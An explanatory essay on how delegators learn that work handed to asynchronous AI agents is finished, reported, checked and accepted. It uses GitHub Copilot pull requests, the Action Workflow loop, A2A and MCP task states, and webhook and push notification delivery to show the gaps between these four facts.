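# How people learn that work delegated to an automated agent is finished, and whether anyone has checked it

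## Finished, reported, checked and accepted: four different facts about delegated work

An asynchronous agent is an AI system that works on a task unattended and reports back later. The delegator, the person who hands over the task, writes a request, does something else, and hears minutes or hours later that the work is done. Many programmers use these agents. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub on 1 October 2025 and found about 1.9 million proposed changes from OpenAI's Codex and 247,000 from GitHub's own agent, Copilot.

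Work delegated to an agent can be called "done" because the program has stopped running, because the agent has reported success, because somebody has examined the result, or because the delegator has looked at the result and decided it is good enough. These are four separate facts, each with its own kind of evidence, and any of the first three can be true while the next is false.

### A bug goes to a coding agent

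Suppose an online shop's order form rejects every postcode typed with a space. An employee describes the fault in an issue, an entry in the project's list of problems, and assigns the issue to Copilot much as she would to a colleague.

When several authors share one master copy of a book, they can agree that nobody writes in it directly. An author who wants to change a chapter edits a separate copy and asks the others to accept the edits. In software, the master copy is the main branch, the edited copy is another branch, and the request is a pull request, which Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes as a comparison between the two branches. The pull request's page gathers what people need for the decision. GitHub's *Pull requests* lists separate tabs for the discussion and reviews, the successive changes, and the automated tests. Merging carries the changes into the main branch,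 and until somebody does that, the shop's form goes on rejecting postcodes.

A pull request can start as a draft, a label for work still in progress. According to GitHub's *Changing the stage of a pull request*, nobody can merge a draft until the author, or anyone with permission to write to the project, clicks "Ready for review". The click changes the label and sends review requests to the code owners, the people responsible for that part of the code, but it doesn't change the code.

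Automated tests are small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result. For the order form, one test might submit "SW1A 1AA" and check that the form accepts it. When all the tests pass, the software behaves correctly on the tested inputs, but this shows little about how it handles others. An approval is a reviewer's recorded statement that the work may go ahead. A project can require one before a merge.

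Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, an undated training unit, describes what the shop's employee would see. Shortly after she assigns the issue, an eyes emoji reaction appears on it. Within seconds, a draft pull request linked to the issue opens, and "Copilot started work" appears in its timeline. The agent then works in its own environment, adding changes to its branch and status messages to the pull request's description. She can watch a live log. When the session ends, "Copilot finished work" appears in the timeline, and she gets a notification requesting her review. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* gives the same order of events, with a draft pull request followed by background work and then a request for review.

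According to the training unit, the project's automated workflows, which usually include its tests, do not run on Copilot's pull requests until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". The request for review can therefore arrive before the project's own tests have run, and the employee's first approval only starts those tests and does not accept the code. The agent may already have run some tests in its own environment. Under another rule described in the unit, the developer who gave Copilot the task cannot approve the resulting pull request. This rule exists to ensure an independent review, but it means the notification goes to someone whose approval does not count.

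What the delegator receives also depends on how the task was started. According to GitHub's current documentation, assigning an issue to the agent always produces a pull request and, at the end, a request for review. A task started from a typed prompt leaves the changes on a branch by default, and no pull request opens until the delegator asks for one.

### The loop from request to satisfaction

Designers of office software had worked out a scheme for exchanges like this one decades earlier. In 1988 Flores, Graves and colleagues, in *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction*, described The Coordinator, a commercial message system in which people labelled what they sent as a request, a promise, a report of completion and so on. The design rested on speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats utterances such as promising as actions in their own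 right. Four years later Medina-Mora, Winograd and colleagues (1992), in *The Action Workflow Approach to Workflow Management Technology*, reduced the scheme to a loop between two parties, a customer who wants something and a performer who does it. It has four phases:

1. **Proposal.** The customer asks for an action and states the conditions that would satisfy the request. (The performer can also open the loop with an offer.)
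2. **Agreement.** The two settle the conditions and the timing, and the performer thereby promises to do the work. Much stays unspoken, because both rely on shared assumptions about how such things normally go.
3. **Performance.** The performer declares to the customer that the work is complete.
4. **Satisfaction.** The customer declares to the performer that the result is satisfactory.

The work happens during the performance phase, but the loop moves forward only when the performer says the work is finished. Medina-Mora and colleagues deliberately built the loop out of what people say to coordinate with one another, and left out the labor that meets the conditions. A declaration of completion is therefore a claim, and the customer decides whether it is good enough. The loop stays open until she declares that it is, unless one of the parties cancels.

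Flores and colleagues warned that "completion is not the same as satisfaction". Their example was a withdrawn request, in which the conversation is complete because nobody owes a further step, but the customer never got what she asked for. In the later system, too, a loop could reach the state "completed" through success, failure or cancellation, and any of these could trigger a clean-up of its subsidiary loops.

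Medina-Mora and colleagues illustrated the loop with the review of a job candidate. A personnel director asks a manager to run the review, and the manager asks several interviewers to submit evaluation forms. Each submitted form counts as that interviewer's declaration of completion, and an interviewer who is a day late gets an automatic reminder. When the last form arrives, the software automatically declares the whole review complete and sends the director a message prompting her to act. She then declares satisfaction or declines to. The automatic declaration establishes that every form arrived, but it doesn't require anyone to have read them.

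The end of the postcode example fits this loop fairly well, but the beginning fits rather badly. "Copilot finished work" is a declaration of completion, and the request for review is the prompt to the customer. The eyes emoji, however, corresponds only to The Coordinator's "Acknowledge" option, a standard reply that confirmed a request had arrived but did not advance the conversation. Copilot then starts work without first agreeing with the employee on what would count as a repair. It receives the issue's title, description and existing comments when the issue is assigned, and does not see comments added to the issue later. If the employee remembers ten minutes afterwards that the delivery form has the same fault and comments on the issue, she changes her own conditions of satisfaction while the agent keeps working to the old ones. GitHub tells users to post such follow-ups on the pull request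 instead.

### Four facts and the gaps between them

The loop records only what the parties declare, so it covers two of the four facts, the agent's report and the delegator's acceptance. It doesn't record whether the agent has stopped working or whether anyone has checked the work.

| Fact | What makes it true | Trace in the postcode case |
|---|---|---|
| The work stopped | The agent's session ends, for whatever reason | The live log ends |
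| The agent says it is done | The agent issues a completion signal | "Copilot finished work" and the request for review |
| Someone checked it | Someone or something other than the process that did the work examines the result | Comments, test results, an approval, or no trace at all |
| The delegator accepted it | The delegator decides that the result satisfies the request | No entry of its own in the sequence; people tend to infer it from the merge |

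An agent's work can stop without the agent reporting that it is finished. Copilot's sessions time out after one hour, and the employee can also end one from the log viewer. In either case, the branch may contain only part of the repair.

An agent can also report completion when nobody has checked the work. Willison came close to this in May 2025, when he tried out Google's agent Jules from his phone, pasting in a long discussion of a feature he wanted and getting back a pull request. At first glance it seemed to cover most of the requirements, but the tests were failing and he noted that he had not fully reviewed it. In the shop, the agent might correct the order form but miss a second postcode check on the payment page. The report "Fixed postcode validation" would be accurate about the form, but customers would still be unable to pay.

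Suppose that a colleague does review the change. He reads the code, runs the tests, tries a few postcodes and approves. But the employee wanted the shop to store all postcodes in one format so that the courier's software could read them, and she never wrote that down because everyone in her department knows it. Although the colleague's review was competent, the result does not satisfy her, so the work has been checked but not accepted.

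Nothing enforces the order, either. A delegator can accept work that no one has checked, and an outsider can't tell this from accepting it after a careful check. By Willison's count, 84.2% of the Codex pull requests had been merged, compared with 61.5% of Copilot's, and a public tracker he found the same day charts this share as a "success rate". A merge shows that someone with permission, or an automatic rule acting for them, let the changes in. The percentage doesn't show how many of the merged pull requests anyone had read.

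Willison also recorded a case in which all four facts were true. In June 2025 he asked Codex to remove stray formatting marks from the previews that social media sites show for his blog, and to include passing tests. The agent stopped after 4 minutes and 12 seconds and returned edits to two templates and one new test, which passed. Willison then opened an actual preview card and saw that the marks were gone. The job was small, and the check took only a glance. The test had already passed, but the agent had written it itself, and the preview card was what Willison had wanted fixed.

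Customers may accept work before they can fully judge it. Paul Pangaro, a systems consultant studying the workflow market for a client, pointed out in *Critique of Action Technologies' "Business Process Methodology"* (1994) that customers can state their conditions only to a limited degree before they have used the product. Real evaluation comes some time after delivery, but the loop had no built-in way to go back and refine work already marked complete. When he raised this with the vendor, its marketing staff replied that one could always add another loop. Pangaro worked from product literature, demonstrations and publications and did not interview users, so his critique offers little evidence of how people coped in practice. The same problem arises with work delegated to an agent. The employee may accept the repair on Monday and learn on Thursday that Irish customers now get an error. Copilot's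 design in effect adds another loop. She mentions the agent in a comment on the pull request, the eyes appear again, and the timeline gains a second "Copilot started work". One pull request can therefore collect several declarations of completion, of which only the last is current.

### Whether the categories fit the work

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, criticized the loop in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993). She argued that systems like The Coordinator carry "an agenda of discipline and control" over the people who use them. She also argued that their labels are inaccurate. Studies of recorded conversation show that a speaker's meaning develops during the exchange, partly through the listener's response, so a label the sender picks in advance settles the meaning too early. She wrote that calling "request" and "promise" simple mistakes the simplicity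 of the category for simplicity in what it describes, as though one could train painters on a scheme of primary colors.

The other part concerned power, since managers can use a system that logs every promise to look up who has fallen short. Suchman cited field reports that people using The Coordinator took up the features that suited them and ignored others, which she thought might explain its success better than the theory did. Flores and colleagues, who designed the program, had already reported that new users sometimes found it regimented. They also admitted that sending an unlabelled "free-form" message did not entirely free users from the labels. Once a "request" label exists, leaving it off tells the reader that you are not making a request.

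Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the example of his grandfather's shop. While the business was tiny, his grandfather paid for goods out of his pocket and put the takings back into it. When it grew, he needed books that followed rules other people shared. Winograd argued that labels for requests and completions serve the same purpose for people too far apart to sort out ambiguities in person. He also argued that the computer programs anyone knows how to build can work only with "fully-rationalized typologies", so a designer who uses computers at all must make categories of some kind.

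He also conceded that explicit structure had worked much better for engineering change orders in a manufacturing division than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory, and that people who live with the categories have to take part in making them. He accepted that it is dangerous to believe any such representation captures what matters to people in a situation. He compared this mistake to that of a bookkeeper who thinks the accounts must be in order because spreadsheets do not make arithmetic errors.

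Suchman (1995), replying to Winograd and twelve other commentators in *Speech Acts and Voices*, said she had never doubted that categories can be useful, but was asking who gets to define them, and for whom. She read The Coordinator's categories as a manager's view of the office presented as everybody's. She acknowledged that she had based her critique on the designers' texts and had not studied the program in use, so her claims about real offices are weaker than her claims about the theory.

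Much of this dispute doesn't apply when the performer is a program, and Winograd's point about typologies holds for the performer's side of the loop. Suchman was defending people whose talk at work did not fit someone else's categories, and a coding agent has no such informal practice to defend. Engineers had to define its states before it could run, and the protocols through which agents exchange work also define fixed lists of states, such as completed and failed.

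Suchman's question about who defines the categories still applies. GitHub decided when the entry "Copilot finished work" appears, and the employee with the broken order form had no say in that decision. Suchman had noted, following Philip Agre, that categories in such systems are technical renderings of familiar words, and "finished" is an example. It describes the state of the session exactly but gives no information about how the form handles postcodes. Her objection also applies when people review the work, because a pull request shows the same approval whether the reviewer read every line or trusted the author's habits.

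The ledger that worried her is also somewhat less effective with an agent. An interviewer who submitted an empty evaluation form in 1992 could expect the director to ask about it, which was part of the reason to trust a declaration that the work was complete. A coding agent faces no such questioning, so its declaration is about as reliable as its record on similar tasks. An employee who does not know that record has to check the work by typing a postcode into the form.

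## Following the work while it runs

The shop's employee has to know that the agent has stopped before she can try a postcode in the repaired form. Copilot's timeline shows her this because GitHub runs both the agent and the timeline. If the agent belongs to another company, her software has to request the agent's status from that company's software, and the two programs need a shared vocabulary for the reply. Two open protocols, which are published rules for the messages that programs exchange, supply one.

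The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers one agent delegating work to another. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects. More than 100 technology companies now support it, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers an agent using a tool, such as a database or a program that writes reports. Its Tasks extension handles tool calls that take too long to wait for. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both protocols. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0*, a programmers' guide published by the foundation, that an agent that receives work through A2A will typically call MCP tools to do it. One request can therefore pass through both protocols.

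### The states, and who sets them

Each protocol gives a task a status from a fixed list. The A2A column below follows Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the version 1 definitions. The MCP column follows the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the specification for the extension.

| State | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has received and acknowledged the task | No such state; a task usually starts as "working" |
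| Working | The agent is processing the task | The server is processing the request |
| Input required | The agent needs more information from the user | The server needs an answer from the client |
| Authorization required | The agent needs a credential or an approval | No such state |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | The request returned a result, even one flagged as an error |
| Failed | The task finished with an error | A protocol-level error stopped the request |
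| Cancelled | Someone cancelled the task before it was complete | The same |
| Rejected | The agent will not do the task | No such state |

A2A has a ninth value, "unspecified", which according to Ghumare exists only because the data format needs a zero value.

Completed, failed, cancelled and rejected are terminal states, meaning the task's status will not change again. In A2A, a client that sends another message to a task in one of these states gets an error, so an employee who dislikes the result can't reopen the task and has to follow up with a new one.

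Under both protocols, the program doing the work (the server) sets the status. The program that handed over the work (the client) can read the status, answer questions and ask for a cancellation, but can't set the status itself. Under MCP, the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but doesn't have to stop, and the task may still end as "completed". An employee who clicks "cancel" and sees an acknowledgement knows only that her request arrived. Her software may also delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request, in which case she never learns how the task ended.

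The server's programmers decide how much evidence a status requires. Ghumare gives the code for a small A2A agent, adapted from the project's sample code. The program reports "working", calls the agent, waits for text, sends that text to the client, and reports "completed" with the message "Done!". It doesn't examine the text before reporting completion. A programmer could add a test, but the definition of "completed" doesn't require one. The client couldn't see the test, because A2A treats the remote agent as opaque and gives the client no access to its tools, memory or plan.

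MCP uses more mechanical evidence. A task counts as completed if its tool call returned any result, and as failed if a protocol error interrupted the call.

The same event can also appear under different names. The software vendor Corti offers two A2A interfaces to its agents, and only one shows "rejected" and "authorization required". The other reports both as "failed" and explains the reason in a message. A client that read only the status on this second interface would treat a task waiting for a credential as failed.

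### One task from request to expiry

Suppose the employee wants a list of every order the faulty form turned away last month. Her assistant program, the client, calls a reporting tool on another company's server. Under the MCP extension, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The client calls the tool and declares that it can handle tasks. The server can answer at once or create a task. If it creates one, it returns an identifier, a status (usually "working"), a lifetime and, optionally, a suggested interval between inquiries. It has to store the task before replying, so the identifier works from the start.
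2. The client polls, which means that it asks for the status at intervals. In the demonstration by Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, which also uses a report-writing tool, the interval is one second and the lifetime is five minutes.
3. The tool needs to know whether to count customers who later ordered by phone. The server changes the status to "input required" and puts the question in its next reply. The assistant shows the question to the employee and sends her answer back.
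4. The server acknowledges the answer with an empty message, possibly before the status changes. A client that polls in between gets the same question again, so it has to recognize the repeat or the employee will see the question twice.
5. The status returns to "working" and later becomes "completed". The reply to the next poll contains the list of orders.
6. The lifetime runs out. The server may now delete the task, and any later inquiry returns an error.

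A task's lifetime starts when the task is created, not when it finishes. With a five-minute lifetime, a report that takes four minutes and fifty seconds leaves the client ten seconds to collect it, though the specification allows the server to change the limit. Vaswani's demonstration report took about thirty seconds, so the client had plenty of time. A client that asks too late can't tell from the error whether the work succeeded.

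An A2A exchange works similarly, but by default the client's first call returns only when the task ends or pauses for input or authorization. The client can ask for an immediate reply instead. Ghumare considers the default reasonable for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, because network equipment may cut the connection before the call returns.

Polling works even from behind a firewall that blocks all incoming traffic, but a client that polls a twenty-minute job every five seconds makes 240 requests, and nearly all of them return "working". A client can instead subscribe to updates. In A2A, the client holds a connection open and the server sends each change as it happens. A2A servers can also post changes to a web address that the client has registered. In MCP, the client sends a list of task identifiers, and the server confirms which ones it will report on. Each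 MCP notification contains the whole task, including any result, so the client doesn't need to fetch anything else.

A client that subscribes to updates may still have to request a task's status. An A2A client can subscribe only to a task that has not reached a terminal state. If the connection drops and the task finishes before the client reconnects, the new subscription returns an error, and the client has to request the task's latest state. MCP servers don't have to offer notifications, and the extension uses polling by default.

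### What "completed" commits the sender to

An A2A server that marks a task "completed" is claiming that it "has finished successfully", in the wording of Google Cloud's reference, but the definitions don't define success. The delegator's request is sent as an ordinary message, with no field for the conditions that would satisfy her, and a task must have an identifier and a status but needs no output. Like Copilot, an A2A server can declare the work complete without first agreeing on those conditions with her, so its claim of success is based on its own standard.

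The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification counts a task as "completed" even when the tool call's result has an error flag. In its example, the result of a completed task reads "Failed to process request: invalid input". The specification forbids servers from marking such a task "failed". It reserves that status for errors, such as exceeding a rate limit, that are reported through JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP uses. Vaswani confirms that the version released on 28 July 2026 works this way. The MCP project's shorter overview describes "completed" only as meaning that the operation has finished.

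This rule is sensible because it separates faults in the exchange of messages from faults in the work. It also means that a poll returns exactly what the original call would have returned if the client had waited, so older programs can handle tasks in the background without changing how they present results. A client that reads the whole result loses no information, but a dashboard that marks every "completed" task green will do so for the employee's report even when the tool has returned only "invalid date range".

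Checking the error flag helps only with errors that the tool itself has detected. Vaswani's demonstration tool writes a simulated report containing the sentence "All stages of the pipeline completed successfully." The task's status is "completed" and the result has no error flag. The tool is openly a simulation, and it shows the messages as Vaswani intended. But a client that needed real research would have received the same status.

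The difference between the two definitions matters most when the two protocols are used together. An A2A agent might call an MCP tool, get back "completed" with an error flag, and then have to set its own status. If the agent's code checks only the tool's status, the agent will report that the task "finished successfully" even though the tool returned an error.

Neither list has a state for "reviewed" or "accepted". The MCP overview recommends using tasks for approval gates and review steps, with the status at "input required" while a person decides. A server could hold the employee's report until a colleague had looked at it. Once the colleague approved it, the status would become "completed", the same as for a report that nobody had opened. Two companies could agree to record a review in an A2A task's free-form metadata field, but other clients would not be built to look for it.

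Leaving acceptance out is defensible because the server writes the status, and the decision to accept the work belongs to the delegator. Her side therefore has to record that decision somewhere else.

### When nothing arrives

If the employee has heard nothing after forty minutes, she can't tell whether the agent is still working, is stuck retrying a step that fails every time, has crashed, or has finished and sent a message that never reached her.

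Polling rules out some possibilities. If the server replies "completed", the earlier message was lost. If it replies "working", she knows that the server is up, but the reply may come from a stored record that remained after the process doing the work stopped. Each MCP task also includes the time of its last update, but this doesn't settle whether work is continuing, because a server can leave the time unchanged while the work goes on. In Vaswani's demonstration, the reply sent during the work gives the same time for the last update as for the task's creation.

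Engineers often detect crashes with a heartbeat, a small message that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the agent's process sends one every thirty seconds and a monitor raises an alarm after three misses, the alarm comes within about ninety seconds of a crash. A shorter interval reveals crashes sooner but produces more false alarms when the network is unreliable. A heartbeat doesn't show whether the agent is making progress, since a process can keep sending heartbeats while it repeats a failing step. The employee learns more from a message such as "order 4,100 of 9,000", provided the number rises.

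Neither protocol's task definitions include a heartbeat. Under the MCP specification, tasks cannot use the protocol's ordinary progress notifications, but servers can include an optional line of text with the status. For A2A, the release notes in NewReleases' *github a2aproject/a2a-go v1.0.0-alpha.2* list a configurable keep-alive for streaming connections in the project's library for the Go programming language. A keep-alive maintains the connection to the server but does not report the agent's progress.

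A time limit ends the waiting, though it doesn't explain the silence. Once an MCP task's lifetime has passed, the client may treat the task as unusable and the server may mark it as failed, even if the work was nearly done. A2A's task definition has no lifetime field, so the client has to set its own limit. The work may also continue after the assistant stops waiting, so if the assistant sends the request again, the employee may end up with two reports. An extra report is harmless, but the same mistake with a payment would not be.

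The assistant needs a task's identifier to ask about its status. If the assistant keeps the identifier only in memory, it loses it when the employee's laptop restarts, so the MCP specification advises clients to save identifiers to durable storage. This became more important in the July 2026 version, which removed the request that listed a client's tasks. Vaswani explains that the protocol no longer keeps sessions, and without them a server had no natural way to work out whose tasks to list.

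A2A, by contrast, added a list of all the tasks a client has permission to see in version 1.0, with a filter for status. Before that, a client that lost its task identifiers lost track of the work, according to the second part of Ghumare's guide. The list also depends on the server storing the tasks. In the A2A project's sample setup, the server keeps them in memory, so a restart erases them.

A "not found" response can mean that the task expired, the server restarted, or the client lacks permission to see the task. A2A servers are supposed to give the same answer for a forbidden task as for one that doesn't exist. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, 0.2.1, had an explicit "unknown" state for identifiers that were invalid or had expired, and it counted that state as terminal.

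### Keeping track of what others owe

Long before agents existed, office workers kept track of outstanding requests, mostly in their email. In *Taking Email to Task*, Bellotti, Ducheneaut and colleagues (2003) studied eleven people, including an attorney, several managers and some researchers. Seven let the team copy their mail, and the team read two to three weeks of it message by message to see how tasks unfolded. The team also filmed participants working through their inboxes for 20 to 60 minutes and interviewed them.

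The hardest tasks depended on someone else acting first, which could take anywhere from a few hours to weeks. The number of messages a person received each day was a poor guide to how overloaded they felt. A better guide was the number of threads they were tracking multiplied by the length of the gaps between messages. During a long gap, the last message in a thread moves down the inbox and out of sight, and nothing else reminds the person that the thread exists. Participants spent about 10% of their email time filing messages they might need later and about 8% looking for messages that belonged to active threads. *Supporting collaborative task management in email* (Whittaker, 2005) likewise ranked collaborative tasks above message volume among the problems people had with email.

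The multiplication is based on very few mailboxes, so it is only suggestive. If a delegator replaces ten agents that each report every five minutes with ten that each work silently for three hours, she gets one thirty-sixth as many messages, but by this measure her tracking load is thirty-six times as high. Agents that work longer unattended might therefore be harder to track, even though they interrupt less. However, Bellotti's participants were waiting for people, who don't answer a status inquiry every five seconds, as an agent could. Software that polls the agents for the delegator could take over much of the tracking, provided it shows her what it finds.

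Bellotti and colleagues built an email program, Taskmaster, based on what they had seen. It listed sent and received messages together, because a sent message often represents a job that someone else now has to do. Colored balls distinguished the user's own actions from other people's, and a bar turned redder as a deadline approached.

A year later, Bellotti, Dalal and colleagues looked beyond email in *What a To-Do*. They first asked eight people to count everything they were currently meant to do. The average was 74 items in 11 places, with only 14% on a list. The researchers then used weekly interviews to follow 287 to-dos among seven busy professionals. By the last interview, participants had dealt with 81% of them, though the true rate may be lower because participants had helped choose which items were followed. They had dropped only 3% without a good reason. The researchers concluded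 that people set priorities well, and that the main burden is making sure nothing important is missed.

Two of the seven had workloads much like running many agents at once. A product manager dealt with about 200 prospective tour operators, and a sales manager had about 300 accounts and leads. The product manager kept a whiteboard listing every account, usually with the last action and its date. The sales manager was often out visiting clients and needed a record he could carry. The researchers called these records "state tracking resources". They suit work with many similar, easily confused threads because they show what happened and when, and the owner works out the next step from that. Someone with thirty agents on similar jobs would probably need a similar record, with the last event and its time beside each job.

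The reminders in the study were often too short to make sense later. The owner of a note reading "Joe the attorney" could no longer remember what to ask Joe. A task identifier, such as the string of 32 letters and digits in Vaswani's demonstration, is even less informative, so a useful record would keep the original request next to it. People were also poor at judging time. Their recollection of how long a task took matched their prediction in only a quarter of cases. A delegator's feeling that an agent should have finished by now is therefore unreliable, and a time limit set at the start is likely to work better.

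The study also found that people were more likely to finish a task within a week when someone was expecting it (77% against 53%). A colleague who has handed over a report may ask the next day whether anyone has read it, but an agent usually won't. Software that lists only running tasks makes this worse. Ghumare's example of the new A2A listing filters for tasks whose status is "working", which is a natural choice. A screen built on that filter would drop the employee's report when the agent paused to ask her a question, and again when the report was ready for her to read.

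## Getting word of completion to a person

When the employee's list of rejected orders is ready, the reporting company's server sets the task to "completed". She is in a meeting with her phone in her bag. For her to find out, the agent's server has to send a message to her assistant's server, which has to pass an alert to Apple or Google. Their service then has to deliver the alert to her phone, which has to be showing it when she looks. The confirmation a sender receives usually shows only whether the next machine accepted the message.

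### From the agent's server to the assistant's

An A2A server sends its updates as webhooks, which are messages that one server posts to a registered address on another. The assistant's server replies to each one with a success code.

Svix's *How A2A push notifications work*, a guide from a company that sells webhook delivery, points out that the protocol has no step for checking that the address belongs to the client. If a programmer mistypes the address, the updates go to a stranger, and they can include the list of orders. A malicious client can also make an agent send updates to somebody else's server.

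Anyone who learns the address can post a false "completed" message to it, and an assistant that doesn't verify the message would accept it. Google's A2A specification requires the client to check that the task is one it expects, and requires the agent to present whatever credentials the client registered. Ghumare recommends a separate secret for each registration. He also warns that a registration held only in memory is lost when the agent's company updates its software, leaving the agent with no address to notify when the running task finishes.

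### At most once, or at least once

If the agent's server posts an update and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the update was lost or the update arrived and the reply was lost. *Delivery guarantees*, part of the documentation for notifications_api_common, a software library for sending webhooks, describes the two policies a sender can follow. Under at-most-once delivery, the sender makes one attempt, so the message may be lost. Under at-least-once delivery, it tries again until it gets a confirmation, so the receiver may get the same message twice. The sender can't guarantee exactly one delivery, because any confirmation can be lost.

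Systems differ in whether they resend a message that fails. The software vendor Zentake makes one attempt, waits ten seconds, and doesn't retry. Open Notificaties, the server that the Dutch library sends to, tries again whenever it gets no confirmation. GitHub doesn't retry automatically, according to its *Handling failed webhook deliveries*, but an administrator can resend a message by hand for three days.

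The A2A specification requires agents to "attempt delivery at least once", so a single attempt is enough even if it fails. This is easy to misread as a guarantee of at-least-once delivery. Retries are optional, and an agent may give up after repeated failures. If the assistant's server is restarting when the only attempt arrives, the agent can comply with the specification without sending another notification about the task. The specification also tells clients to expect duplicates, so the assistant has to handle both missing and repeated notifications.

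Retries also take time. The Dutch library waits 25 × 4ᶜ seconds before each retry, up to a maximum of 52,000 seconds, where *c* is the number of retries it has already made. With the default settings, the retries come 25 seconds, about 2 minutes, 9 minutes, 35 minutes, 2 hours 22 minutes, 9½ hours and just under 24 hours after the first attempt. If the receiving server recovers after 36 minutes, just after the fourth retry, the fifth won't come for another hour and three quarters, and the message will count as delivered even though it is nearly two and a half hours old.

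Svix suggests that the receiver recognize duplicates by the task's identifier together with the change of state, so that a second report of the same task reaching the same state has no effect. That works for "completed", which happens only once. But a task can enter "input required" twice, and an assistant that followed the advice literally would discard the second question as a repeat of the first. An A2A status can include the time of the change, which would distinguish the two questions, but the field is optional.

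*Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics* (Panke, 2026) proposes that the sender give each event an identifier and keep it the same across retries. Receivers that remove duplicates would store identifiers for at least 24 hours. The document is one person's draft, which no standards body has adopted. Panke wrote it because senders currently follow their own conventions, and receivers have to adapt to each one.

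### Comparing alerts with the stored state

At-least-once delivery ends when the receiver acknowledges the message. Panke defines an acknowledgement as a sign only that the receiver got the message, not that it processed or saved it. If the assistant's server replies with a success code and crashes before saving the message, the sender won't resend it. GitHub advises its users to run a scheduled script that looks for failed deliveries and resends them, but the script would miss this one because GitHub's log shows it as a success.

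If the completion message is lost, the assistant can still look up the task's status on the agent's server. Fourthwall, a platform for online shops, describes its webhooks as at-least-once in *Webhook ordering guarantees, delivery constraints, and best practices*, but warns that delivery "is not always guaranteed". It tells customers who need consistent data to run reconciliation jobs, which periodically fetch the current data and correct for any missed messages.

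For A2A, a reconciliation job could work like this:

1. Every ten minutes, the assistant asks the agent's server for all tasks whose status has changed since a little before the last successful check. The protocol's task list has a filter for this.
2. It reads every page of the answer. A page holds 50 tasks unless the client asks for another number, and never more than 100.
3. It compares the tasks with its own record of what it has told the employee.
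4. It sends an alert for every finished or paused task that is missing from that record.

The time filter also returns finished and paused tasks, which a filter for "working" would miss. With this check, a lost webhook delays the notification by about ten minutes at most, whatever caused the loss. The job can't recover a task that the server no longer has a record of.

Another approach is to store the result first and have the notifier read it from storage. In Restate's *Notify when ready*, a vendor's example, the agent writes its answer to a record that survives restarts, and a separate program waits for that answer before sending an email. If the user asks for the email after the agent has finished, the program sends it at once because the answer is already stored.

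### From the notification service to the phone

Once the assistant's server receives notice that the work is finished, it sends an alert through Apple or Google. It addresses the alert to a device, using a code the app obtained when it registered on that device. If the employee gave her old phone to her son without signing out, the alert may appear on his screen.

According to Apple's *Sending notification requests to APNs*, Apple's push service may reorder alerts, delay them based on the phone's battery, and in some cases not deliver them. If the phone is off or offline, the service can hold an alert for up to 30 days, but it stores only one per app, usually the latest. If four agents report to the same app while the employee is on a flight, she might land to find one alert. Apple's *User Notifications updates* conflicts with this by listing a June 2024 option for storing several alerts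 per app, so it is safer for developers to assume that only one will be stored.

In Firebase Cloud Messaging, Google's service for Android, a newer alert may replace an older one that is still waiting, according to Firebase's *Non-collapsible and collapsible messages*. Messages that apps process themselves don't replace one another by default. While a phone is offline, the service stores up to 100 of these messages for each app. When an app reaches the limit, the service discards all its stored messages, including the newest. Once the phone reconnects, the app gets a special message saying so, and it then typically reconciles by fetching everything afresh from its own server.

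Firebase's *Understanding FCM Message Delivery on Android* (2024) estimates that apps that don't keep their device codes up to date are likely to lose 15% of their messages to inactive devices. Many of these devices are probably old phones that nobody uses, so the figure doesn't measure how many alerts active users miss. The guide also warns developers that a message counts as "delivered" once it reaches the device, even if the app fails to show the banner.

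Even when a notification banner appears, it can hold very little information. Apple limits an ordinary alert to 4 kilobytes, so a long list of orders has to stay on the server. At a glance, the recipient probably sees only a title and a word such as "completed", and has to open something to find out more.

### What current products send, and to whom

The table compares alerts from GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Warp. Warp is a terminal, a window for typed commands, in which people run several of these agents at the same time.

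| Alert | What sets it off | Where it appears | Does an agent's question get its own alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, review request | The agent finishes work | The delegator's GitHub notifications | No |
| Copilot, live phone notification | A session is in progress, completed, failed or cancelled | The phone | No |
| Warp | The agent finishes, needs input or meets an error | Inside Warp, or on the desktop if Warp is in the background | Yes |
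| Codex, built-in alert | A turn ends, or the agent wants approval for an action | The terminal or the desktop | Only for approvals |
| Codex, external command | A turn ends | Wherever the user's own script sends it | No |
| Claude Code, notification event | The agent wants permission, or is waiting for input | Wherever the user's own script sends it | Only for permissions |

Copilot's two alerts overlap, since both announce the end of a session. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date*, Copilot also rewrites the pull request's title and description when it acts on the delegator's comments, so the title in a later alert may not be the one she remembers. The live phone notification shows the pull request's title and one of the four states, and tapping it opens the pull request. GitHub offers it only for sessions that run in the cloud, including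 those of other companies' agents such as Codex and Claude. The first notification has a button that turns the feature off, so a delegator who once found it annoying may get no live updates for later sessions.

In Warp's *Agent Notifications*, "complete" means that the agent "finished its task successfully", and "request" means that it is blocked until the user responds. When the user is in another tab, the alert appears as a small box in the corner and disappears after a few seconds. At most two boxes are visible at once, and a new one replaces the oldest. A sidebar keeps the full list, but Warp marks an alert as read as soon as the user opens the agent's tab for any reason.

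When one agent hands parts of a job to others, Warp shows only the parent agent's alerts in the boxes and the sidebar. Warp does this to keep the list from filling up with minor changes, which is reasonable for completions. But if a subordinate agent stops to ask permission for a command, the user gets no alert and has to notice the request in a separate status bar or in the parent's transcript.

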